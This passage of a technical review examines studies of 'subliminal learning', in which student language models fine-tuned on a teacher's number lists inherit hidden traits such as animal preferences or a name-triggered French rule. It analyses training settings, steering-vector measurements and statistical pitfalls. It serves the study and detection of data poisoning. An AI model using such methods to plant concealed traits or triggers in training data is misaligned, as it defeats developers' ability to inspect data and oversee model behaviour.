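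The results are limited by how Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate. They picked it by looking at the outcome, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate the effect. Choosing the best rank has the same problem. Someone who fine-tunes a model on number lists would not know about the hidden preference and would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts new lists from the same teacher. When Feng and colleagues also tried this rule, transfer still fell as rank increased for the cat and the dolphin, but owl and dog students picked up little at any rank because the chosen rates were too low to transfer the preference.

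The tuned results would need control students trained at every learning rate in the grid, each compared with trait students trained at the same rate. A high learning rate may also increase drift, so a control trained at an ordinary rate would not be a fair comparison for a trait student trained at the most favourable rate.

### Regularisation and the amount of data

Feng and colleagues explain their results by regularisation, meaning any constraint, such as a low LoRA rank, that limits how freely a model can change to fit its training data. If a low rank strengthens transfer because it constrains the student, then other constraints should strengthen transfer in high-rank students.

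They tested this with two standard penalties, which shrink the entries of A and B after each update. For an entry θ, a learning rate η and a penalty strength λ, the rules are

L2: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

L1: θ ← sign(θ) · max(|θ| − ηλ, 0).

The L2 penalty shrinks every entry by the same proportion. The L1 penalty takes the same amount off each entry and sets the smallest ones to zero. With 10,000 cat lists and no penalty, a rank-128 student never named the cat. With a tuned L1 or L2 penalty, it named the cat about 80% of the time, compared with 62% for a rank-8 student without a penalty. Feng and colleagues chose the penalty strength by its effect on the preference, but that choice can hardly explain a rise from 0% to 80%.

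The amount of data mattered as much. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank transferred the cat preference strongly. Full fine-tuning needed a million lists to transfer the dog preference. Feng and colleagues argue that more data also constrains the student. It can memorise 10,000 lists, but as the number grows, it becomes simpler to learn the teacher's general habits, and the preference comes with them.

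More lists also mean more weight updates, which could explain the gain even if memorisation played no part. To check, they trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes, or about 6,000 updates. The students soon memorised the lists. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it stayed below that of students trained on 25,800 different lists for two passes, or about 800 updates. Extra updates therefore seem to increase the preference a little, but much less than new lists do.

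Regularisation doesn't explain all the results. When the teacher was steered instead of prompted, transfer was about equal at all ranks from 1 to 256. The lowest ranks also had no advantage for more complicated traits. When Feng and colleagues repeated Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, in which a student answers in French if a prompt contains a woman's name, transfer was strongest at ranks 3 to 8 and weaker at ranks 1 and 2. In the letter-counting experiment, ranks 1 to 128 worked about equally well. Feng and colleagues suggest that a simple preference needs only a small change to the model, which a rank-1 student can make, while a rule with a condition needs more capacity.

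This suggestion fits the animal results, but each of the two complicated traits had only one teacher. The teacher of the French rule was a rank-8 LoRA model, so the best student rank might depend on the teacher's rank rather than the rule's difficulty.

### Plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies each weight's gradient g by the learning rate:

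θ ← θ − ηg.

Adam, the usual choice for language models, and its variant AdamW divide by the typical size of each weight's recent gradients. Leaving out small corrections, the rule is

θ ← θ − η · m/(√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one weight has gradients 1,000 times as large as another's, SGD moves it 1,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts.

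Blank and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred to Qwen students trained with Adam but not to those trained with SGD. The gap remained when they adjusted the learning rates so that both kinds of student ended with a similar training loss. They attribute it to a small fraction of the LoRA weights with unusually large gradients, which dominate the updates under SGD and obscure the weak signal of the preference. When they froze those weights and gave all the others one common scale, the preference transferred without Adam's separate scale for each weight.

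Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as AdamW. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. The table shows the results for both disputed settings.

| Study | Teacher | Plain SGD | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Prompted | Transfer | No transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Prompted | No transfer | No transfer in Qwen, Llama or OLMo |
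| Morgulis and Hewitt | Steered | Transfer | Transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Prompted | Transfer from 100,000 lists, none from 10,000 repeated lists | Transfer from 500,000 lists, none from 25,800 |

The results on full fine-tuning are consistent with each other. With full fine-tuning, prompted teachers pass on their preference only when they write far more than the usual 10,000 lists. Steered teachers probably leave a stronger signal, and Morgulis and Hewitt found that 10,000 of their lists were enough. Feng and colleagues confirmed this for the owl, the cat and the dog, although the effect was weaker than with LoRA for the owl and the cat. Nief and colleagues are still right that, in the standard experiment, full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists from a prompted teacher doesn't transfer the preference. But the effect can't be an artefact of LoRA if it also appears without LoRA when there is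 more data or a teacher that leaves a stronger signal.

The results on SGD are harder to reconcile, partly because SGD needs a much higher learning rate than Adam. Morgulis and Hewitt used 0.3 for three of their models and 1 for the fourth, and Feng and colleagues used 3, compared with 0.0002 for AdamW. SGD would hardly train the student at all at Adam's rate. But this can't explain the failure that Blank and colleagues report, because they matched the training loss.

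The amount of distinct data explains more. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 cat students with SGD for about 4,500 updates. Students trained on 100,000 different lists picked up the preference, but those that saw 10,000 lists 30 times each did not. With AdamW, the preference transferred even from the repeated lists. These results agree with those of Blank and colleagues, where SGD failed with 10,000 lists. They also show that an adaptive optimiser makes transfer easier but isn't necessary.

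It does not explain why SGD succeeded for Nief and colleagues, whose standard datasets also hold 10,000 lists. Their datasets may have been favourable draws, since the draw matters so much, or some detail of the procedure may differ. The two teams could distinguish between these explanations by exchanging lists, because a favourable dataset should also work in the other team's training program.

### What a null result can mean

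Several preferences that failed to transfer in one study have transferred in another. Feng and colleagues report that the original study found no transfer of kangaroo or leopard preferences in Qwen. At rank 1 with a tuned learning rate, they transferred the kangaroo preference with both training seeds they tried, but still could not reliably transfer the leopard preference. Blank and colleagues found that peacock preferences did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten.

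Blank and colleagues found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer in Qwen, and that adding a steering vector taken from the teacher's prompt did not make the model name either animal. They concluded that a trait transfers only if such a vector can reproduce the prompt's effect. Feng and colleagues transferred both preferences strongly at rank 1, within a narrow range of unusually high learning rates. They measured how often the student mentioned its animal when it described a perfect weekend or explained how a computer works. They collected only 40 answers per student, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the untrained model almost never mentions rabbits or frogs in such answers. If the result holds up, the steering test predicts which preferences transfer easily under one recipe, but preferences that fail it can still transfer under another.

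The test question can also hide an effect. When Feng and colleagues asked their students for a favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", yet these students mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers. Judged only by their pick rate of zero, they would have counted as failures.

Repeating an experiment guards against some false nulls but not others. Suppose half of all datasets from an owl teacher are good enough to shift a student under a given recipe. Six new datasets would then all fail only one time in 64, so six failures would be strong evidence that the recipe doesn't transfer the preference. But if the learning rate is too low, all six will fail however good the datasets are, and their agreement will make the null result look more certain than it is.

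A positive control addresses this problem. The experimenters train another student with the same recipe on data known to transfer a trait, such as numbers from a steered teacher. If that student changes and the owl student doesn't, the recipe can transfer something, and the failure probably lies with the owl data. If neither changes, the owl result is uninformative. Even a successful positive control doesn't rule out the recipe as the cause, because settings that block a weak signal can still let through a steered teacher's strong one.

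A developer who wants to know whether one planned training run will change a model can test that exact run with a matched control student, and a null result answers the question. The same result is of little use to someone publishing a dataset, because others will train on it with their own rank, learning rate and system prompt.

Apparent transfer between different models also needs to be checked against baseline drift. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57–80% of its answers. Blank and colleagues had found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, and the results might differ because Feng and colleagues used a hundred times as much data. But a rise of a few points could also be baseline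 drift, which moved the rates of some OLMo and Qwen students by about five points. A Llama student trained on a million lists from an unmodified Qwen teacher would show how much of the rise comes from the cat prompt.

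## Measurements inside the student

A student that answers "cat" a few percent of the time may have a faint preference for cats, or may only have drifted. Several teams have therefore checked whether fine-tuning moved the student's hidden states, its internal representations of the text, in the direction of the teacher's trait.

### The teacher's shift and the student's shift

Blank and colleagues first measured what the system prompt does to the teacher. They ran the base model on number requests twice, once with the trait prompt and once with a neutral one, and recorded the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reply. The average difference over the requests x is

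v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)].

It can serve as a steering vector for a model without the trait prompt. The student's vector compares two models under the same neutral prompt:

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)].

The cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors agree in direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b)/(|a||b|).

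Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so a student that moved a tiny distance in exactly the right direction would score 1.

Blank and colleagues averaged this similarity over all layers and tracked it through the first 1,000 weight updates. It rose steadily in the trait students. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for every trait's vector. Baseline drift therefore explains little of the rise. The measurement uses only number requests, so refusals, spelling and long-winded replies can't affect it.

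A similarity of 0.1 is small but probably not due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Real hidden states are less evenly spread than random vectors, so chance similarities between them can be larger. Still, training on any numbers may move a model slightly in a direction that the trait prompts share.

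To test whether the similarity is specific to the trait, Blank and colleagues subtracted the average vector across traits from each teacher and student vector. Each student's remaining vector still closely matched its own teacher's, and its similarity to the other teachers' vectors was typically near zero.

Amjith and colleagues found a larger shared part. The raw similarity between student and teacher averaged 0.63 over 30 students, but the teachers' directions had similarities of 0.88 to 0.98 with one another. After centring within each category of three teachers, a student's similarity was 0.31 with its own teacher and −0.15 with the other two. The −0.15 is not separate evidence. Three centred vectors sum to zero, so if they are about equally long, a student's similarities with them must also sum to about zero. There is stronger evidence in the fact that all 30 students were closest to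 their own teacher, which would happen by chance one time in three for each student. The students had moved only about a quarter of the way along their teachers' directions.

### Adding and removing the vector

A student's hidden states could shift towards the teacher's vector without that shift causing the new preference. Blank and colleagues therefore tested whether each vector was sufficient to produce the trait and whether it was necessary. They repeated each test with three seeds.

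| Vector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's | Add it to the base model while it answers questions | The base model names the trait significantly more often |
| Student's | Undo the shift along it in the trained student | More than half of the trait behaviour disappears |
| Teacher's | Add it to the base model, without a trait prompt, while it writes numbers | Students trained on these numbers pick up the trait |
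| Teacher's | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes numbers | Students trained on these numbers show almost none of the trait |

To undo the student's shift, they replaced only the part of its hidden state that lies along the vector. With u for the student's vector scaled to length 1, the rule is

h_student ← h_student + [(h_base − h_student) · u]u.

The intervention leaves everything orthogonal to u as it was after fine-tuning. It disrupts the model less than setting the component along u to zero, which could put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

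The results held in Qwen and in Gemma 3 4B, though Gemma's preferences were much weaker to begin with. In one variant with a fine-tuned teacher, students named the cat in 19.2% of their answers. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of this preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

"Sufficient" needs some qualification, because Blank and colleagues chose the layer and the strength separately for each test. In Qwen, they added the teacher's vector at three times the size of the shift that the prompt itself produces, although only at one layer. They also report that the student's vector does not fully reproduce the cat preference in Qwen, and that removing it does not fully eliminate the preference.

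These tests rely on the model's answers. Blank and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the cat teacher's number lists. Its average loss was 0.727 nats per token, and the cat prompt lowered it by 0.141. Adding half of the teacher's vector at the marker that opens the reply lowered it by 0.045, about 32% of the prompt's reduction. The vector therefore accounts for part of the pattern in the numbers, but most of the prompt's effect on them comes from something else, at least when the vector is added only at that position.

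### Steering as a predictor of transfer

If students learn a vector, preferences should transfer only when adding that vector to the base model changes its answers. For 16 animals in Qwen, Blank and colleagues compared how often the steered base model named each animal with how often a trained student did, and found a correlation of 0.752. The steered model never named the raccoon, rabbit, giraffe or frog, and none of those four preferences transferred. Steering also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

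This comparison is meaningful only if the steering is moderate. Blank and colleagues found that a strongly steered model names the animal whatever the question, even when asked for its least favourite. In the Llama and OLMo tests, they used the steering strength that made the model name the animal most often on favourite-animal questions while keeping that rate below 10% on negative questions.

The correlation is based on only 16 animals, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. Part of the correlation may come from the animals' starting rates. Both quantities are pick rates, not gains over a control, so an animal that Qwen already names often would tend to score high on both even if steering and training had little effect. Comparing the gains over the base model and a control student would remove this effect.

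Feng and colleagues later transferred the rabbit and frog preferences with other training settings, so the four failures are not fixed properties of the animals either.

Blank and colleagues say the failures occur because the prompts for these animals give a vector with little meaning, which a student can learn without any visible change. To test this more directly, they replaced the system prompt with a steering vector. Some vectors came from prompts for a style, such as pirate speech or Shakespearean English, and others were random. For each vector, they generated 100,000 number lists and trained students with three seeds.

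Every student learned its teacher's vector. Activation similarity passed 0.5 within 1,000 updates, even when the vector was random. But the students' ordinary writing changed only when the vector had a clear effect on the teacher's writing. Students learned the vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang, which rarely changed the teacher's style, but did not pick up those styles. High activation similarity is therefore good evidence that something passed from teacher to student, but not that the student's preferences changed.

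### Recovering a vector from the numbers

Morgulis and Hewitt looked for the signal in the data instead of in a fine-tuned student. They froze the base model and trained a single vector, along with its strength and the range of layers where it acts, to maximize the probability of the steered teacher's lists. They trained on 10,000 lists without using the teacher's vector. They measured the cosine similarity between the recovered vector and the teacher's, averaged over four seeds. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the nine animals.

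| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 (tiger) | 0.84 (penguin) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.59 (owl) | 0.86 (dog) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 (tiger) | 0.60 (panda) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 (owl) | 0.73 (lion) |

As a control, they ran the same procedure on numbers from an unsteered model. The similarity was close to zero, so the number task alone doesn't lead the procedure to an animal's vector.

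Morgulis and Hewitt also checked what the recovered vectors mean by adding each one to the base model at increasing strengths and collecting the model's answers to neutral questions such as "Who are you?". GPT-4o read the answers and guessed the hidden bias, and another model scored the guess from 0 to 3. For DeepSeek, the guesses scored 3.00 for eight of the nine animals and 2.88 for the eagle.

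When the experimenters subtracted the vector from the teacher's hidden states instead of adding it, the fine-tuned student's hidden states generally moved the opposite way, whereas drift from the number task would push both students in the same direction. The shift also appeared on unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of Bulgaria, and was largest around the layers where the experimenters had steered the teacher.

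In preliminary experiments, Morgulis and Hewitt could not recover vectors from prompted teachers' data. Hadley and Gultepe report the same contrast between steered and prompted teachers. Steering vectors they trained on a steered teacher's data passed on the preference, but those trained on a prompted teacher's data did not reliably do so.

This failure seems to conflict with the claim that a prompt works much like a steering vector, but both findings can hold if a single vector captures only part of what a prompt does, as the 32% figure suggests. Blank and colleagues calculated their vector by running the model with and without the prompt, which is much easier than finding it from the numbers alone. Fine-tuning can also change a student in more complicated ways than adding one vector. The prompted data may still contain a trace of the animal, since Hu and colleagues usually recovered the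 right animal from such data by searching for a prompt. Vector recovery is therefore a poor test for hidden traits in data of unknown origin, because a near-zero result could mean either that there is no trait or that the teacher had a prompt.

### Drift along a trait direction

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that sounds similar but uses the log-probabilities a model gives to fixed one-word answers, not hidden states. For owls, there are ten questions, and each compares "Owl" with "Cat", "Dog", "Tiger" and "Whale".

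They first score the base model under eight prompts that favour owls and six that don't. The differences give each question a weight, and the weights form a vector w. With ℓ for the list of log-probabilities, the drift of a student is

drift = w · (ℓ_student − ℓ_base).

The zero point is the base model before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also compare ordinary students with students whose drift they restrain during training, but they don't train a student on numbers from an unmodified teacher. Without this control, the measure can't separate the effect of the owl prompt from that of the number task. It also still depends on one-word answers.

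The comparison with four other animals removes any change that affects all five equally, but number training can affect them unequally. In the Qwen students that Blank and colleagues trained on OLMo's numbers, the rates for cats, dogs and tigers fell by about 40%, 50% and 70%. If the log-probabilities fell in proportion while "Owl" and "Whale" stayed level, and all ten questions had equal weight, the owl drift would be about +1.9 even if the students had no preference for owls. Liu and colleagues measured +8.3 for owl students in Qwen, which is too large to explain this way. But students of the cat-loving teacher in Llama 3.1 8B reached only +0.9, which could easily be baseline drift.

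To test whether the direction matters, Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever the drift left a narrow band around zero. They compared this penalty with one on a random direction at right angles to the owl direction and one on a direction built from shuffled animal labels. The table gives averages over three seeds in Qwen.

| Training | Owl drift | Answers naming the owl |
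|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 1.1% |
| No penalty | 8.3 | 15.4% |
| Penalty on the owl direction | 0.0 | 2.0% |
| Penalty on a direction at right angles | 3.8 | 13.0% |
| Penalty on the shuffled direction | 1.9 | 2.6% |

The penalty with shuffled labels suppressed the owl preference almost as well as the penalty with correct labels, although more drift remained. Limiting drift along the owl direction prevents the preference, but so does restraining the answers to animal questions in a way that has little to do with owls.

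In Llama, drift also occurred with almost no change in stated preference. Students of a whale-loving teacher had a drift of +4.3, but they named the whale in 0.6% of their answers, compared with 0.5% for the base model. There were no students of an unmodified teacher, so the drift can't be attributed entirely to the teacher's love of whales.

One of their experiments does hold the number task constant. They took number lists from a single cat-loving Qwen teacher and ranked them by how much more probable they were under an owl prompt than under prompts for other animals. They split the ranking into six groups of 10,000 lists and trained one student on each. The students trained on the two highest-ranked groups named the owl in about 16% of their answers, and the other four did so in 0.8% or less. All six trained on the same teacher's numbers, so the number task alone can't explain the gap.

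The drift fell steadily from +12.2 in the highest group to −0.6 in the lowest. In the third group it was still +3.0, but that student named the owl in only 0.8% of its answers, slightly less often than the base model. Each group had only one student, so the point where the preference disappears may depend on the seed.

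## Repeated runs and correction for many comparisons

With one student per group, an experimenter can't tell how much a second student trained the same way would differ from the first. Repeating the run helps only if the repeats vary whatever could have produced the result by chance. The more animals, ranks and prompts an experimenter tries, the more likely at least one is to show a rise by chance.

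### What counts as one observation

Suppose a control student names the owl in 5% of its 5,000 answers and a trait student does so in 8%. If every answer were an independent test of the owl prompt, the gap would be about six standard errors wide, and chance would produce one that large about once in a billion experiments. That would establish that these two students differ, but not that the teacher's trait caused the difference. Two students of the same unmodified teacher would also differ, because they train on different lists or start from different LoRA matrices. Collecting more answers measures each student more precisely, but the comparison still has only one student per condition.

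Collecting n answers from every student adds a third term to the variance of an average pick rate over k datasets with m students each, which is then roughly

σ_D²/k + σ_T²/(km) + p(1 − p)/(kmn),

where p is the pick rate, and σ_D and σ_T are again the standard deviations between datasets and between students of one dataset. More answers shrink only the last term, which is already tiny.

Some published error bars cover only the variation from sampling answers. When Blank and colleagues tested their steering vectors at several LoRA ranks, they calculated 95% intervals from 500 sampled answers. Their cat students averaged 67.7%, and an interval calculated this way would extend about 4 points either side of that average. The interval across the six runs extends nearly 19.

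Van der Weijden and colleagues calculate their intervals across five students, which is much better. With s for the standard deviation of the five pick rates, a 95% interval for the average is

average ± 2.78 · s/√5.

The five students share one dataset, though, so s reflects σ_T alone and the interval leaves out the larger variation between datasets.

This omission can produce false positives even when the teacher has no trait. Suppose an experimenter trains five students on each of two datasets from the same unmodified teacher. If datasets vary as much as students do, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level will find a significant difference more than a third of the time. If datasets vary three times as much, it will find one about three times in four. The two datasets do have different effects, but no trait in the teacher causes the difference.

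What counts as one observation depends on the question. To test whether one particular dataset shifts a model, researchers can train several students on it and count each student as an observation. The claim that owl-loving teachers pass on their preference covers all the datasets such teachers might write, so each dataset counts as one observation, however many students train on it. The simplest design trains each student on a separate dataset.

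Six runs is a small sample, even when each run uses a separate dataset. Nief and colleagues draw bands of 1.96 standard errors around their averages over six datasets. That multiplier is meant for large samples. With six datasets it should be 2.57, so their bands cover the true average about 89% of the time instead of 95%.

Kim and Choi count a pair of runs as one observation, and their results show why the size of an average isn't enough to judge an effect. In Llama students with fine-tuned judges and invented syllables, the transfer score S averaged 0.0264 for the otter–beaver pair and 0.0270 for the elephant–tiger pair. However, 15 of 16 pairs of runs moved in the judge's direction for otter–beaver, compared with 10 of 20 for elephant–tiger. The p-value is below 0.001 for otter–beaver and 0.25 for elephant–tiger.

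### Ten animals, ten chances to be wrong

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. The chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests, called the family-wise error rate, is

1 − 0.95^m.

If no real effect exists and each animal is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 animals and 56% for the 16 that Nief and colleagues tested. Van der Weijden and colleagues compare 10 animals, six actors and six politicians in three models and on two tasks, which makes 132 comparisons. If none of the effects were real, about six or seven of those comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level.

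Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten animals, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.005. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, which is important here because the animals usually share control students.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer effects. For ten tests, the experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. All tests before that point count as significant.

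The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, a weaker criterion defined as the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Its limit for the i-th smallest of ten p-values is i × 0.005. The experimenter finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

The table applies the three rules to invented p-values for ten animals. The other five p-values are all above 0.06.

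| Animal, by p-value | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni's correction accepts two animals, Holm's procedure four and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure five.

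Kim and Choi applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their 46 combinations of model, judge, task and animal pair. Without correction, 24 passed a one-sided test at the 5% level, including two in which the student moved away from the judge's animal. At a 5% false discovery rate, 17 remained, all in the judge's direction, and about one of them could be expected to be false. They also count an 18th result as established, though its false discovery rate is 5.6%. The Bonferroni threshold for 46 tests is 0.0011, which would also exclude two Llama results with p-values of 0.002, for sloth–lemur and warbler–slug.

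Zhao and Zhong applied Holm's procedure to their tests of whether related traits rise together, but they ran one test per trait-transfer matrix rather than one per trait. They had only one student for each teacher, so they had no repeated runs from which to test whether an individual trait, such as the love of emerald, passed on.

### How many students a test needs

A permutation test compares two groups of students without assuming the shape of their distribution. The experimenter pools the pick rates of five trait students and five control students, splits the ten rates into two groups of five in all 252 possible ways, and counts how many splits give a difference at least as large as the real one. If every trait student scores above every control student, only the real split and its mirror image give a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079.

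With five trait students and five control students, the smallest p-value the test can give is 0.0079, which is above the 0.005 that Bonferroni's correction requires for ten animals. Even trait students at 90% and control students at 3% would not pass. Holm's procedure wouldn't help, even if all ten animals gave 0.0079, because its first threshold is also 0.005. Six students in each group can pass, because the smallest possible p-value is then 2/924, or 0.0022.

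| Students in each group | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most comparisons it can survive under Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | None |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00058 | 85 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 | 321 |

A t-test can give much smaller p-values with five students, because it assumes that the pick rates follow a bell curve. Five values are too few to check this, and pick rates near zero are usually lopsided. Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Its limit for the second-smallest of ten p-values is 0.01, so it would count two animals as significant if both had p-values of 0.0079.

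Van der Weijden and colleagues could have trained six students per condition instead of five with little extra compute. With ten animals and one control, this would have raised the total from 55 to 66 students per model. Their whole study took about 518 GPU-hours for 1,094 runs, so the 11 extra students would have taken roughly five GPU-hours, plus the time to generate a separate dataset for each one.

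Smaller groups can support only weak conclusions. Feng and colleagues transferred a kangaroo preference with two training seeds. Comparing two students with two others allows only six splits, so the p-value can't be below 0.33. Amjith and colleagues had three students of the cat-hating teacher, and only one of them often named the cat as a hated animal. Comparing three students with three others can't give a p-value below 0.10, and these three don't separate cleanly from students that never name the cat.

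### Searching for the best setting

Every rank or prompt an experimenter tries is another comparison, even if the paper highlights only the best one. Suppose that number training leaves the true rate of owl answers at 5% at all ten ranks tested, and that each rank's average has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten averages will typically be about 8%, while a control student at one fixed rank will score about 5%, so comparing the two shows a false gain of about 3 points.

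Nief and colleagues publish 496 average pick rates for the cat, eagle, owl and wolf across ranks and prompts. If none of the preferences had transferred, about 25 of those averages would differ significantly from a correct baseline by chance at the 5% level.

Putting the control students through the same search over ranks is better than applying Bonferroni's correction for every setting, which would be too strict because neighbouring ranks tend to give similar results. The experimenter trains control students at every rank, picks their best rank by the same rule, and compares the best trait result with the best control result. The experimenter can then run a permutation test, shuffling whole datasets between the two groups and repeating the choice of rank after each shuffle. Each animal counts as one comparison, however many ranks the search covered.

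For the 16 animals in Nief and colleagues' study, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0031, and a comparison of six datasets against six can produce a p-value below it. Training control students on six datasets at each of ten ranks would add 60 runs, and the same controls would serve all 16 animals. Each run takes just under an hour, and the study already has roughly 10,000 runs, so the addition would be small.

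Tang and colleagues come closest to this design, since they compared every trait student with the highest control from the same sweep. All ten of their teacher-student combinations gave a p-value of 0.00005, or 0.0005 after multiplying by ten to correct for the number of comparisons. Even transfer between Pythia and OLMo remains significant, although only 14% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points among them.

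These small p-values are valid only if the shuffled runs are interchangeable. If many runs trained on numbers from the same teacher, an unusual dataset would shift all of them together, and shuffling the runs one by one would understate how often such a shift happens by chance. This can hardly matter for students of the same Pythia model, 97% of which beat every control, but it could matter for the weaker combinations.

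Experimenters can also avoid the problem by choosing the setting without looking at the preference, as Feng and colleagues did in one of their sweeps. They can instead choose the rank with some datasets and measure the effect with others.

The same risk applies to the choice of outcome. Before training students on pairs of colours, Zhao and Zhong fixed the list of pairs and named a main outcome, the average rank of the two colours when 30 colours are ranked by gain. It came to 6.3 for aligned pairs and 7.5 for opposed pairs, a modest difference. In the main text they instead emphasise the gap between the two colours' gains, which was 3.0 nats for aligned pairs and 5.4 for opposed pairs. They call this measure exploratory and give no significance test for it, because the 100 students share colours and a single control. Weighting every colour equally, instead of every pair, changes the average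 ranks to 6.0 and 9.9, so the main outcome also depends on the weighting.

### Each animal as one replication

Van der Weijden and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons, and say they follow the original study in this. They argue that their claim concerns whether transfer occurs broadly, with "each entity serving as one replication rather than an independent hypothesis test". They also warn readers not to treat a narrow interval for a single animal as significant.

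The argument is sound for a single broad claim, which needs only one test and therefore no correction. But that test has to treat the ten animals as the sample and give failures as much weight as successes. The argument also doesn't cover claims about individual animals, such as the finding that the effects for the eagle, panda and phoenix were slightly larger than in the original study.

For the ten animals in Qwen, the simplest such test is a sign test on the direction of each change. At most seven of the changes were increases, which gives a two-sided p-value of at least 0.34, twice the 17% chance of seven or more increases. With six increases, the p-value would be 0.75. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least nine increases.

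The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also takes the size of the changes into account. It ranks the ten changes from smallest to largest by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the decreases. If the three decreases, for the elephant, dog and tiger, were the smallest changes, the sum would be 6 and the p-value 0.027. If they ranked fourth, fifth and sixth, the sum would be 15 and the p-value 0.23. So the evidence for broad transfer among Qwen's animals depends on how far those three fell.

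A test that also uses the students of other animals would be stronger. For each animal, the experimenters could calculate how much more often the students of that animal's teacher name it than the other students do, then average this difference over the ten animals. They could then reassign the ten datasets to the ten animals at random and recalculate the average. There are 3,628,800 possible assignments, so the p-value can be very small even with one dataset per animal. The five students trained on each dataset stay together when it is reassigned, so sharing a dataset no longer makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

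A significant result would still apply only to animals like these ten, which van der Weijden and colleagues reused from the original study. It would also show only that the average effect is above zero, and a few animals with large effects could produce that.

### Sorting the reported effects

The table groups the main results by whether correcting for many comparisons or the choice of setting could change the conclusion. The grouping and the calculations below the table are based on the published figures but do not appear in the original papers.

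| Effect | Published figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, Qwen (van der Weijden and colleagues) | 0.06% in control students, 78% in trait students | Too large for correction to matter |
| Cat, Qwen, six seeds (Blank and colleagues) | 2.0% in the base model, 67.7% in trait students | Too large for correction to matter |
| Owl, Qwen, 250,000 lists (Feng and colleagues) | 92–100% at ranks 2 to 256 | Too large for correction to matter |
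| Same Pythia model (Tang and colleagues) | 97% of students above every control | Too large for correction to matter |
| Eagle, Qwen, 10,000 lists (Nief and colleagues) | 4.7% in the base model, 6.5–71.9% depending on rank | Depends on the setting |
| Owl, Qwen, 10,000 lists (Nief and colleagues) | 1.3% in the base model, 0.6–21.4% depending on rank | Depends on the setting |
| Wolf, Qwen, 10,000 lists (Nief and colleagues) | 8.9% in the base model, 1.0–50.4% depending on rank | Depends on the setting |
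| Kangaroo, Qwen (Feng and colleagues) | Transfer in two of two seeds, within a narrow range of learning rates | Depends on the setting |
| Elephant, dog and tiger, Qwen (van der Weijden and colleagues) | Trait students below control students | Indistinguishable from drift |
| All traits, Ministral (van der Weijden and colleagues) | Almost no difference from control students | Indistinguishable from drift |
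| Animals, two Llama 3 models (Hu and colleagues) | Very little change after training | Indistinguishable from drift |

For the cat, the interval across six seeds implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the 66-point rise is nine standard errors. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which is still only 0.004 after multiplying by 16 for the number of animals. The test assumes that each seed also drew new lists. This compares the student with the base model, but the control student of Li and colleagues named the cat in only 2.9% of its answers, so drift can't account for the rise.

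The Trump result would fail a permutation test with Bonferroni's correction, because a test of five students against five can't pass with more than six comparisons. It still belongs with the large effects. An average of 78% means that at least four of the five students named him, since three could bring the average to only 60%. In the Qwen experiments with ordinary number training, drift has moved pick rates by up to about ten points. The five students can't show how large the effect would be with new lists. A second dataset from the Trump-loving teacher might give 40% or 95%, and no correction for multiple comparisons addresses that.

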